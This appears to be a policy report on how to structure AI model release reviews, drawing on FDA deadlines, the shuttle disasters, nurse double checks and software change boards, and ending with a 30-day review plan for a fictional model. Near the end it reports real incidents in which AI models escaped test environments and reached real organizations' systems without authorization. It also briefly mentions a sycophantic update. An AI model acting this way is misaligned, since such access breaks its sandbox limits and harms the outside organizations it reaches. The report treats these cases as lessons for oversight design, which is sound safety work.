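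Relying institutions can help catch mistakes without each having a veto. Before reviewing the plan for one ethically difficult study, a reviewing board held a separate consultation day where the relying institutions could raise concerns. This was extra work, but it gave the board more readers while changes were still easy to make. A cloud host and a government agency could do the same by sending the tester their questions before she starts. They could also use some of the time they save to run a test that she didn't, which is more likely to reveal an error than rereading her report.

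## Drug approval deadlines and what they did to safety

Hospitals that rely on a single ethics board still have to wait for that board's decision. Drug companies also have to wait, since they can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. In 1992 Congress tied the agency's funding to review deadlines, and since 2008 researchers have argued about whether the FDA approved unsafe drugs because it was rushing to meet them.

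### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) reports that the agency's critics complained less about the drugs it rejected than about how long it took to approve the rest. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency committed to deciding on most applications by a set date. If it missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. Congress has to renew the law every five years, and the current version expires on September 30, 2027.

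Reviews became much faster. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts today's median approval time at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, which cover drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatments. Comparing an old average with a new median exaggerates the change, because a few very slow reviews raise an average much more than a median. The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the law, credits the law with the whole improvement. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts critics' worry that the law made the FDA too dependent on drug companies' money.

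### How the clock works

The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets the current targets. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six, counted from the end of a 60-day filing period. These deadlines fall about 12 and 8 months after the application arrives, the same as the Chamber's medians, so the typical approval comes at about the time of the deadline.

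| Event | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|
| The application is incomplete | The FDA can refuse to file it, so the clock doesn't start |
| The company submits major new data or analysis during the review | The FDA may add three months, once per review |
| The FDA needs to inspect a factory that the company left off its list | The FDA may add three months |
| The FDA refuses approval and lists the deficiencies | The FDA has met the deadline; a corrected application gets a new one of two or six months |
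| The deadline passes without a decision | The drug remains unapproved while the review continues |

The FDA has promised a decision, which can be a refusal. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives preliminary first-round approval rates of 76% for the previous year's priority applications and 68% for the standard ones. The Chamber complains that the agency refuses too many drugs that it later approves, often because of factory problems. Such a refusal delays the company, even though the reviewers have met their deadline.

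If the FDA misses a review deadline, the drug isn't approved by default. No law requires the agency to meet the deadline, as KFF Health News noted. Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* described a wave of missed dates that COVID-19 only partly explained. The agency later met all ten of its review targets for fiscal 2024.

The FDA's target is to meet the deadline for 90% of applications, so it could let one in ten run late. That allowance would be useful for the hardest cases, but the agency seems reluctant to use it. In the preliminary figures for fiscal 2025, it had met the deadline for every new drug application on which a decision was due.

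Congress may soon give reviewers another way to extend a deadline. The proposal for 2028 to 2032 keeps the existing timelines, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a factsheet from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a new extension for applications with problems found in a factory inspection. The company could meet the FDA to discuss its repairs, and the agency could then extend the deadline once, by three months. Reviewers would no longer have to choose between refusing a drug that was almost ready and approving it before they were satisfied. The FDA is due to send its final proposal to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

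### Approvals bunch before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood of approval had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines, approvals in the sixth month had been unusually rare.

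The original deadline for standard drugs was 12 months, and approvals peaked in the twelfth month. After Congress shortened the deadline to 10 months in 1997, the peak moved to the tenth month. The deadline seems to be the only plausible cause of the shift.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had first reported this bunching in 2008 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Among drugs submitted since 1993, they also compared those approved in the two months before the deadline with those approved at any other time. They looked for later safety withdrawals, new black-box warnings (the most prominent safety warnings on a US drug label), and dosage forms, such as a particular tablet, that the manufacturer had stopped selling. The 2012 study repeated the comparison for 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007.

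| Later problem | Odds ratio, 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline. These estimates are very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. In the 2008 study, the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Discontinued dosage forms are the weakest measure of safety, since manufacturers often drop products that don't sell.

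### Haste, hard cases or misclassified drugs

FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal in 2008. Carpenter stood by the finding and, with three new co-authors, extended it in the 2012 study. Two signatories of the FDA's letter, Michael Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, then joined Andreas Schick in a rebuttal. *Time Enough for Safety* argues that the 2012 study left out obvious alternative explanations and contained several clear errors. When the three researchers corrected the data and added plausible controls, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

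The FDA has an interest in defending its own record, but a few misclassified drugs could easily change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the FDA approved 150 drugs just before the deadline, of which 8 were later withdrawn, and 187 at other times, of which 2 were. The odds ratio is 5.2, but it falls to 2.0 if two of the eight withdrawn drugs were actually approved at other times. The small number of withdrawals also weakens the rebuttal, because a study with so few can miss a real effect. Schick and colleagues deposited their data in a public archive, and Carpenter and colleagues promised to release theirs, so an outsider could settle how each drug should be classified by comparing both datasets with the FDA's records.

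Even if the link survives that check, the deadlines may not have caused it. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them may still be waiting when the deadline approaches, and they would have had more safety problems whenever the FDA approved them. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the disease, the drug's priority status and how many drugs already treated the same condition. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had spent a similar time in review before deadlines existed, and found the same pattern.

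This is good evidence against the idea that risky drugs simply take about a year to review. It is weaker evidence against the idea that reviewers put off their hardest decisions until the deadline. In that case, approvals of risky drugs would cluster near the deadline without any drug becoming riskier, and the total number of safety problems would stay the same. If haste is to blame, the total should rise. Comparing totals from before and after 1992 would not be enough to distinguish the two explanations, because medicine and safety monitoring also changed.

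The best evidence that haste makes approvals less safe comes from calendar deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. This finding doesn't depend on who was right about the FDA's deadlines. The date doesn't make a drug harder to evaluate, but regulators choose which drugs to finish before a holiday, so hard cases could explain part of the link.

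Carpenter and colleagues also use data on the FDA's advisory committees of outside experts to suggest that haste might do harm in the last stage of a review, when the agency settles the label's warnings and the plan for managing risks. A reviewer could be right to approve a drug and still omit a warning that doctors need.

Random assignment would help show whether haste or hard cases cause the safety problems. The FDA could give some applications, chosen at random, two extra months of review and track the drugs' safety after approval. Those drugs should have fewer problems if haste is the cause, and about as many if hard cases are. The 2026 proposal includes an outside study of the timing and reasons for FDA decisions, but its stated aim is to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions. An AI company could run the experiment more easily by giving some reviewers, chosen at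 random, a few extra days and counting the serious flaws found within a month of release.

The bunching is well established, while the harm to safety is plausible but unproven. Even if the harm is real, the deadlines may have done more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

### What silence should mean

The FDA's deadlines put pressure on the reviewer without giving the applicant a right to approval. Other reviews with a time limit could treat a missed deadline as approval, as refusal, or as a reason to send the decision to someone more senior.

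| If the reviewer doesn't answer | Pressure on the reviewer | Pressure on the applicant | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release is approved | Must object in time or lose the chance | Little reason to help the reviewer finish | A release that nobody has examined |
| The release is refused | None, unless lateness carries a penalty | Must chase the reviewer or find a way around the review | A veto without reasons |
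| The decision goes to a named superior | Must answer or lose control of the decision | Must persuade the reviewer or the superior | A superior who cares more about the launch |

Treating silence as approval is the fastest rule and the easiest to exploit. A launch team could submit a thousand pages just before a holiday and wait for the deadline to pass. A careful reviewer would protect herself by objecting on the last day to anything she hadn't finished reviewing, so the rule could produce more refusals than its designers expected. The 30-day access period for government testing of AI models is close to this rule, because companies don't have to wait for an answer.

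If silence counts as refusal, a dangerous model can't be released just because a reviewer was on vacation, but the reviewer loses nothing by delaying. The FDA's system adds a penalty to this rule. An unanswered application stays unapproved, and the agency's funding is at risk if it misses too many deadlines. The penalty makes reviewers answer, but a quick refusal avoids it as well as a quick approval does. It also stops working once a deadline has passed, because the decision is then late no matter how fast the reviewer works.

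Escalation avoids the second problem, because somebody else takes over the decision as soon as the reviewer is late. US law has a slow version of this for government rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, people harmed by an agency's delay can sue to make it take an action the law requires. Inside a company, a named executive could take over the same day.

Executives are a risky choice, though, if they also answer for revenue. A launch team that expected its boss to be more sympathetic than the reviewer would have a reason to withhold test results until the reviewer ran out of time. To guard against this, the reviewer's deadline should start only when she has a complete file, as under the FDA's filing rule. If the team then changes the model substantially, she should get a fixed extension, like the one the FDA can take after major new data. The executive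 needs a deadline too. If it passes without a decision on a model that could cause irreversible harm, the release should wait, and the board will know who is responsible for the delay.

Escalation would still leave reviewers rushing to finish before the deadline. The FDA tries to prevent this by setting earlier dates within each review. It aims to complete its main scientific reviews before a meeting with the company late in the process. For a standard drug with no advisory committee, that meeting usually takes place at least three months before the deadline. Proportionally, a ten-day AI safety review would finish its main tests by day seven, leaving three days to argue about the results and write the warnings.

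## What a further signature adds: shuttle launches, hospital double checks and software changes

Deadlines can make reviewers answer sooner, but a company also has to decide how many reviewers to ask. Organizations often respond to an accident by requiring another approval. NASA added a safety signature to shuttle launches after losing Challenger. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines, and many software companies send changes to a board outside the team that wrote them. Each field has some evidence on whether the extra check catches mistakes that others missed.

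### Seven levels of review before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, where rubber rings called O-rings should have formed a seal.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA approved launches through a flight readiness review that moved up four levels of management. Contractors at Level IV certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. NASA's project managers reviewed these certificates at Level III, and the shuttle program manager then reviewed them at Level II. About two weeks before launch, the associate administrator for space flight chaired the Level I review. Managers met again the day before launch to deal with unfinished work and new problems.

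Challenger's boosters got even more attention. A chart in the records of the Presidential Commission's hearings lists seven levels of readiness review for them, followed by the final check a day before launch and the entry "no concerns" about the joint.

Engineers had worried about that joint for years. Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding erosion in a backup O-ring, it placed a constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six consecutive flights. The officials in charge at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-rings.

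More levels of review would probably not have helped, because each level relied on what the level below had reported, and the lower levels had left out the O-rings.

### The night before the launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, nearly stopped the launch anyway. On January 27 they learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and soot had got past some of them. At a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

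NASA's managers disputed this. George Hardy, a senior engineering official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol a veto. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer argued for it. Then a senior executive asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers decided to recommend launching.

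When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, and by morning Marshall's director had heard that Thiokol and NASA had settled the matter. Mulloy phoned the shuttle program manager late that night about bad weather in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. He later told the commission that they were "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". Four top officials testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. One of them, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had known.

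Thiokol was used to proving to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly had photographs of the soot but little data on how the seals behaved in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that proof was impossible, because five of the seals held even on the day of the accident. The engineers could only have shown that the risk was too high.

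Mulloy had a reasonable complaint, though. The launch rules set no temperature limit for the joints, the shuttle had flown 24 times under those rules, and Thiokol was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch. He said the limit might have delayed the flight until April. Thiokol's objection had the form of the serial vetoes that make release reviews frustrating, but it was right. A company that wants fewer late objections should gather evidence earlier instead of making objections harder to raise. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on the seals, which would have allowed them to raise the problem before the readiness reviews.

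The episode also shows that a veto can fail when its holder depends on the people who want to go ahead. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. An outside AI tester who hopes for another contract from the developer could feel the same pressure.

### Columbia and the burden of proof

According to the Presidential Commission, nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference about the O-rings, and none of them sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

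NASA responded by creating a safety office at its headquarters, and by 2003 that office was signing the certificate of flight readiness. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why the signature added so little. The shuttle program paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the program and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analysis, so they could either accept the engineers' work or argue against people who almost always had more information.

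On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck its left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but the program's managers refused. Foam had hit shuttles so often that the managers regarded it as a maintenance problem. They saw no reason to get pictures without evidence of danger, which the engineers couldn't provide without pictures. "NASA inverted this burden of proof", the accident investigation board wrote. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, but the mission's management team spent three minutes on the subject. The safety staff at the meetings were largely silent. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

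An AI company could have the same problem if safety testers had to show that a model was dangerous before they got the computing power or access needed to find out. The testers who had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o but no numbers to support them were in a similar position. Completely reversing the burden of proof would not work either, because nobody can prove a model is safe in every respect. A more practical rule would require the launch team to answer a specific doubt, either by running the test the reviewer asks for or by explaining in writing why it won't.

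### An independent technical authority

The Columbia board wanted to remove control of technical rules from managers who also had to meet a budget and a schedule. It proposed an independent authority, funded by NASA headquarters, that would own the technical requirements, decide on every waiver, determine what counted as an anomaly and independently verify launch readiness. The shuttle program had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards in its most critical categories, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

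In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch. The Columbia board considered this solution imperfect but agreed that such a body should be able to stop a launch. It also warned that extra layers of protection are not always the best choice, because they make an organization more complex.

Its best numerical evidence came from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies launches for the US Air Force. Expendable rockets it verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different rockets and spent different amounts on preparing them. Aerospace also did much more than sign a certificate. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, started work at the design stage, and did years of its own analysis before issuing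 an approval letter.

NASA adopted parts of the proposal. It traces both its technical authority and its protection of dissent to the Columbia board (NASA, 2013), and it wrote both into its rules for spaceflight projects (NASA, 2007). NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, all outside the management of individual programs.

The separation was weaker inside projects. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* allowed the engineer who held this authority to also serve as the project's systems engineering manager. In some cases the project manager also had to agree to the appointment. NASA argued that this could still be an effective check. The argument has some merit, because someone who works on a project every day knows more about it than a visitor does. But the arrangement resembles the overlapping roles that the board criticized at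 Johnson. Independent funding took even longer. Fifteen years after the board asked for it, NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) approved a plan to identify the minimum set of independently funded authorities and find the gaps.

### The right to a formal dissent

The 2007 rules also let people at NASA take a disagreement to higher management. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires the objection to have a sound rationale, and the person raising it must consider it important enough for a higher-level decision and specifically ask NASA to record and resolve it. Milder remarks, such as "The other alternative is better", don't qualify. In 2020 NASA renamed the procedure Formal Dissent, and a case can now rise level by level to the agency's head, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

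This procedure lets a reviewer send a decision to more senior people without giving that reviewer a veto. On the night before Challenger's launch, it could have taken the argument past Marshall to the officials who later said they had known nothing about it. But Boisjoly worked for a contractor, and POGO, a group that monitors the US government, notes in *Stifling Dissent* that some agencies let only their own employees use such channels. An AI company would have to decide whether outside testers could use its procedure.

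It is hard to tell how often formal dissent works. NASA's training slides mention many dissents that led to improvements, while POGO found few public cases at any agency where a dissent channel had changed a decision. Both could be true, because a dissent that quietly fixes a problem rarely makes the news. A company could avoid this uncertainty by publishing how many dissents it receives each year and how many change the outcome.

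### What a second nurse adds

Hospitals can measure the effect of a second check more easily than NASA can, because nurses give medicines many times a day and an observer can count the mistakes. In a double check, two nurses verify the patient, the drug and the dose before one of them gives the medicine. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, the term can cover very different practices. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the expected answer and the second confirms it.

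For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses.

| What the nurses did when the rules required a double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
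| No check, or an incomplete one | 231 | 6.5% |

Double-checking these doses made no clear difference to the error rate. The odds of an error were 11% lower than without a full check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Because almost every check was primed, the study can't show whether independent checks work. It mainly shows that a hospital can require a second nurse to check and still almost never get a separate opinion. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand checks.

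The results were better when double-checking was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. Perhaps nurses asked for a check when they were unsure, so the second person focused on a real doubt. Or careful nurses may ask for more checks and also make fewer mistakes.

Staff often skip parts of a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, the median participant completed one of the seven steps in a double check. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the most commonly completed step. The 2026 review attributes poor compliance to interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that a check is unnecessary.

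Other studies do not settle whether double-checking reduces errors. Koyama and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed thirteen studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found a significant reduction in errors, one found none, and the third measured only how often nurses complied. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that the review found too little evidence to conclude that two people make fewer errors than one, but the paper's own data showed a 30% lower risk of missed doses when staff double-checked.

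A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, also supports double-checking, since errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked the medicine. But the audit included only errors that had occurred, so it can't show how many errors double-checking prevented.

*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborns. Units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the likelier explanation is that units with more errors, or better reporting, had chosen targeted checks.

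In a release review, someone who reads a finished safety report and signs it is doing a primed check. For an independent check, a company could give a second expert the raw conversations with the model and ask for a rating before showing them the first expert's. Anthropic's red-teamers, for example, scored Mythos 5.1's help with biology on a scale from 0 to 4. Two experts could separately score a sample of the same conversations, and the company could see where they differed by two points, which a second signature on the first score could not reveal.

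### Outside approval of software changes

Software companies face a similar choice when they change a system that customers already use. A colleague on the same team can review the new code, or the team can send the change to a manager or an outside committee, often called a change advisory board.

Google's research program DORA uses surveys to compare how software teams work with how well they perform. It measures speed by how often a team releases changes and how long each change takes to reach users. It measures stability by how long it takes to restore service and by the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure.

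The program's best-known result, published in the 2018 book *Accelerate*, is that teams needing outside approval were slower to release changes and to recover from failures, while approval had no correlation with the change fail rate, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. *Accelerate* called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". The data came from surveys between 2014 and 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

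DORA's 2019 survey led to the same advice. *Streamlining change approval* reports that outside approval slowed teams down and that there was no evidence it was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends review by a colleague while the work is under way, with automated tests to catch problems early. DORA also found that teams performed better when everyone understood how to get a change approved, even if the process stayed the same. The guidance still relies on the 2019 report, so its evidence predates today's AI coding tools, which can produce code faster than a colleague can read it.

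Slow approval may also make each release riskier. A team that has to wait for a board tends to save up changes and release them together, so more can go wrong at once and it is harder to tell which change caused a failure. DORA found support for this in its data. OpenAI's sycophantic update, which combined several changes, may be an example from AI.

These findings are all survey correlations, so they do not show that approval boards cause poor performance. DORA notes that companies often add approvals after a run of failures, so struggling teams would have more boards even if the boards did no harm. Similarly, if boards are more common at companies with fragile systems, an equal failure rate could mean that the boards are preventing some failures. Randomly assigning similar changes to different kinds of review would give a much clearer answer.

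The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, studied technology changes using company data as well as questionnaires. Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of changes at the firms the FCA studied caused an incident in 2019. The rate was 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency ones. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that the firms' review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms they had never rejected one. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the FCA suggested that the boards might be working more like flight control, coordinating changes instead of checking their quality.

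A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If about 96% of major changes cause no incident, a good board should approve most of them, and a team that expects questions may fix its mistakes before the meeting. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA also found more successful changes at firms with longer-established governance arrangements. But a board that has never rejected anything could probably coordinate just as well without a veto. DORA similarly recommends that boards keep teams informed and advise on difficult business decisions, while people closer to the code check the details.

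### When another approver helped

The three fields measure different outcomes, but it is possible to compare what the extra approvers had to work with.

| Extra approver | Basis for the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upper levels of NASA's readiness review | Reports from the level below | Missed the O-ring problem |
| Aerospace Corporation | Its own analysis and tests | Fewer failures than commercial launches, in a rough comparison |
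| Second nurse, when the rules required one | Usually the first nurse's answer | No clear effect on errors |
| Outside software board | Often little direct knowledge of the change | Slower delivery, with no link to fewer failures |

Extra approvers were most useful when they redid some of the work themselves. This fits the calculations on shared test reports in "What theory predicts when approvers are added". The doses that nurses chose to double-check may be an exception, because a second person may help even without new evidence if the first has a real doubt. An AI company could therefore let any reviewer call in a second expert on a difficult finding, instead of requiring two experts for every finding.

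Good evidence isn't enough, though. Thiokol's engineers had tests, photographs and years of experience with the joint, and they identified the danger in time. They failed to stop the launch because their managers controlled Thiokol's answer and NASA's managers decided what to pass on. Another reviewer with the same evidence and the same boss would probably have failed too. Letting the engineers speak directly to the launch director would have been more useful.

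Experiments support the idea that responsibility spreads too thinly, but most come from outside these fields. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students talk over an intercom and then played a recording of one participant having a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% when they believed one other person was listening and 31% when they believed four others were. If five people each independently had a 31% chance of acting, at least one would act 84% of the time, so the group would be no more reliable than one person alone.

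Reviewers have more reason to act than strangers on an intercom, because checking is their job. Most of the studies of nurses and software teams didn't measure whether people tried less hard because a colleague was also checking, and a missed check on a busy ward may mean only that no second nurse was free. The shuttle reviews suggest more strongly that reviewers rely on one another. Marshall's director did not pass on the concern about the O-rings, partly because others had told him that Thiokol and NASA's best engineers agreed. An AI company can reduce this risk with little effort by giving each reviewer a question that nobody else is answering, such as whether the model's refusals hold up against a particular kind of attack.

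### Faults too rare to affect the averages

The strongest objection to the software and hospital evidence is that averages can hide the failures that matter most. A change fail rate counts a misplaced button and a bank-wide outage as one failure each. In the FCA's data, technology changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of the most severe ones.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes and 160 fail. One of the failures is a catastrophe that does as much harm as a thousand ordinary failures. If a review board catches half of all such catastrophes and nothing else, then on average it lowers the failure rate from 1.6% to 1.595%, a difference too small for a survey to detect, but cuts the total harm by 43%. Review boards could therefore be well worth having even though DORA found no link between them and the failure rate.

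A good safety record can mislead in the same way. Counting Columbia, two of NASA's first 113 shuttle flights ended in disaster. At that rate, the chance of 24 flights in a row without a disaster is about 65%, so the 24 before Challenger were weak evidence that the joints were safe. After Columbia, NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing a crew. The chance of that would have been about 67% even if none of its reforms had worked.

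This is a good reason to distrust averages, but it only weakly supports adding signatures. Challenger and Columbia were the kind of rare catastrophe that extra approvals should prevent, yet both times the danger got through many levels of approval. A company worried about such risks should spend its effort on reviewers who can run their own tests and take an objection to the person who decides.

An AI company can also learn from smaller failures, which preceded both shuttle accidents. Soot had got past the O-rings on earlier flights, and foam had struck a booster two missions before Columbia's last. For an AI company, the warning might be a jailbreak that worked for a few days or a model that exceeded its permissions without causing damage. After each one, the company could record which reviewers had seen the evidence before release and whether any of them had raised the problem. It could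 then learn whether an extra reviewer was noticing anything the others had missed, without waiting for a catastrophe.

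## A worked review plan for one model release

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model called Linnet, which is better than its predecessor at writing code and answering biology questions. Customers will use Linnet through the company's own servers, so the company can withdraw it if something goes wrong. The CEO is the accountable decision-maker and wants to release it within 30 working days (six weeks). Nobody has tried this plan as a whole. Evidence supports several of its parts, but most of the exact deadlines are a matter of judgment.

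Outside testing takes up most of the six weeks. The plan gives testers 20 working days, the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that more time gives testers more expert hours, but the model may change so much in that time that the version they test differs from the one the company releases. Twenty days would be generous by current standards, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. There is no good evidence that 20 days is better than 15 or 30.

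### Writing the argument before the tests

The CEO can't judge from test results alone whether Linnet is safe enough, so the company writes a safety case to argue from the evidence that it is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Linnet's scope is use through the company's servers with its filters on, so the case would not cover releasing the weights. One objective is that Linnet must not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The argument might be that Linnet is capable of giving that help but its safeguards reliably prevent it, and the evidence would include experts' attempts to get past those safeguards.

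The main objection is that a company can write such an argument at the end, to justify a decision it has already made. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the result "paper safety". They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

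Feakins and his co-authors reply that a proper safety case starts with development and accumulates evidence until the system is retired. Linnet's team therefore drafts its case during training and gives reviewers the draft before day 1. This makes paper safety less likely but can't rule it out, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. The plan also uses the safety case more modestly, as a record of which evidence each claim depends on, so that when the model changes, the company can look up which claims to recheck.

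### The schedule

The company starts everything it can on day 1, because working in parallel saves time even when one reviewer is slow.

| Day | What happens | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | The company hires outside testers and writes down the grounds for a veto; testers develop their methods on earlier snapshots | None of this needs the final model |
| 1 | Engineers freeze the release candidate; biology tests, checks on weight security and legal drafting begin | Reviewers need only the frozen model or the company's records |
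| 1–2 | Engineers confirm that each environment for cybersecurity tests is isolated | Those tests can't safely start without this |
| 3 | Cybersecurity tests begin, along with loss-of-control tests in which Linnet runs code; government testers start too | Isolation is confirmed |
| 10 | Testers share interim results | The lawyer can draft most of the EU Model Report |
| 20 | Biology tests end | They have had 20 working days |
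| 22 | Cybersecurity and loss-of-control tests end | They have had 20 working days |
| 25 | Security, misuse, loss-of-control and government sign-offs are due | Reviewers have three days to interpret the last results |
| 27 | Legal sign-off is due | The lawyer must compare the company's claims with the final results |
| 29 | The CEO decides | The CEO has had the complete file for two days |
| 30 | The company sends the Model Report to the EU's AI Office and releases Linnet | The report must include the reasons for going ahead |

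The plan sets aside two days to check isolation because of incidents that Anthropic reported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. In three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew. By September, Anthropic had counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

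Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, state clearly what the model may access, and monitor tests in real time so they can stop any that go out of bounds. For Linnet, a named engineer at each testing organization records that the isolation check is complete, and only tests that could reach a network have to wait for it.

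Skipping the check could delay the release by far more than two days. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and had resumed the external ones by August 31. A five-week pause would use up most of Linnet's schedule.

Government testers start on day 3, at the same time as everyone else. Their findings are due on day 25, which is when the 30 calendar days in the June executive order run out if day 1 is a Monday. If the NSA has designated Linnet a covered model, only trusted partners get access on day 30, and the CEO decides separately when to open it to the public.

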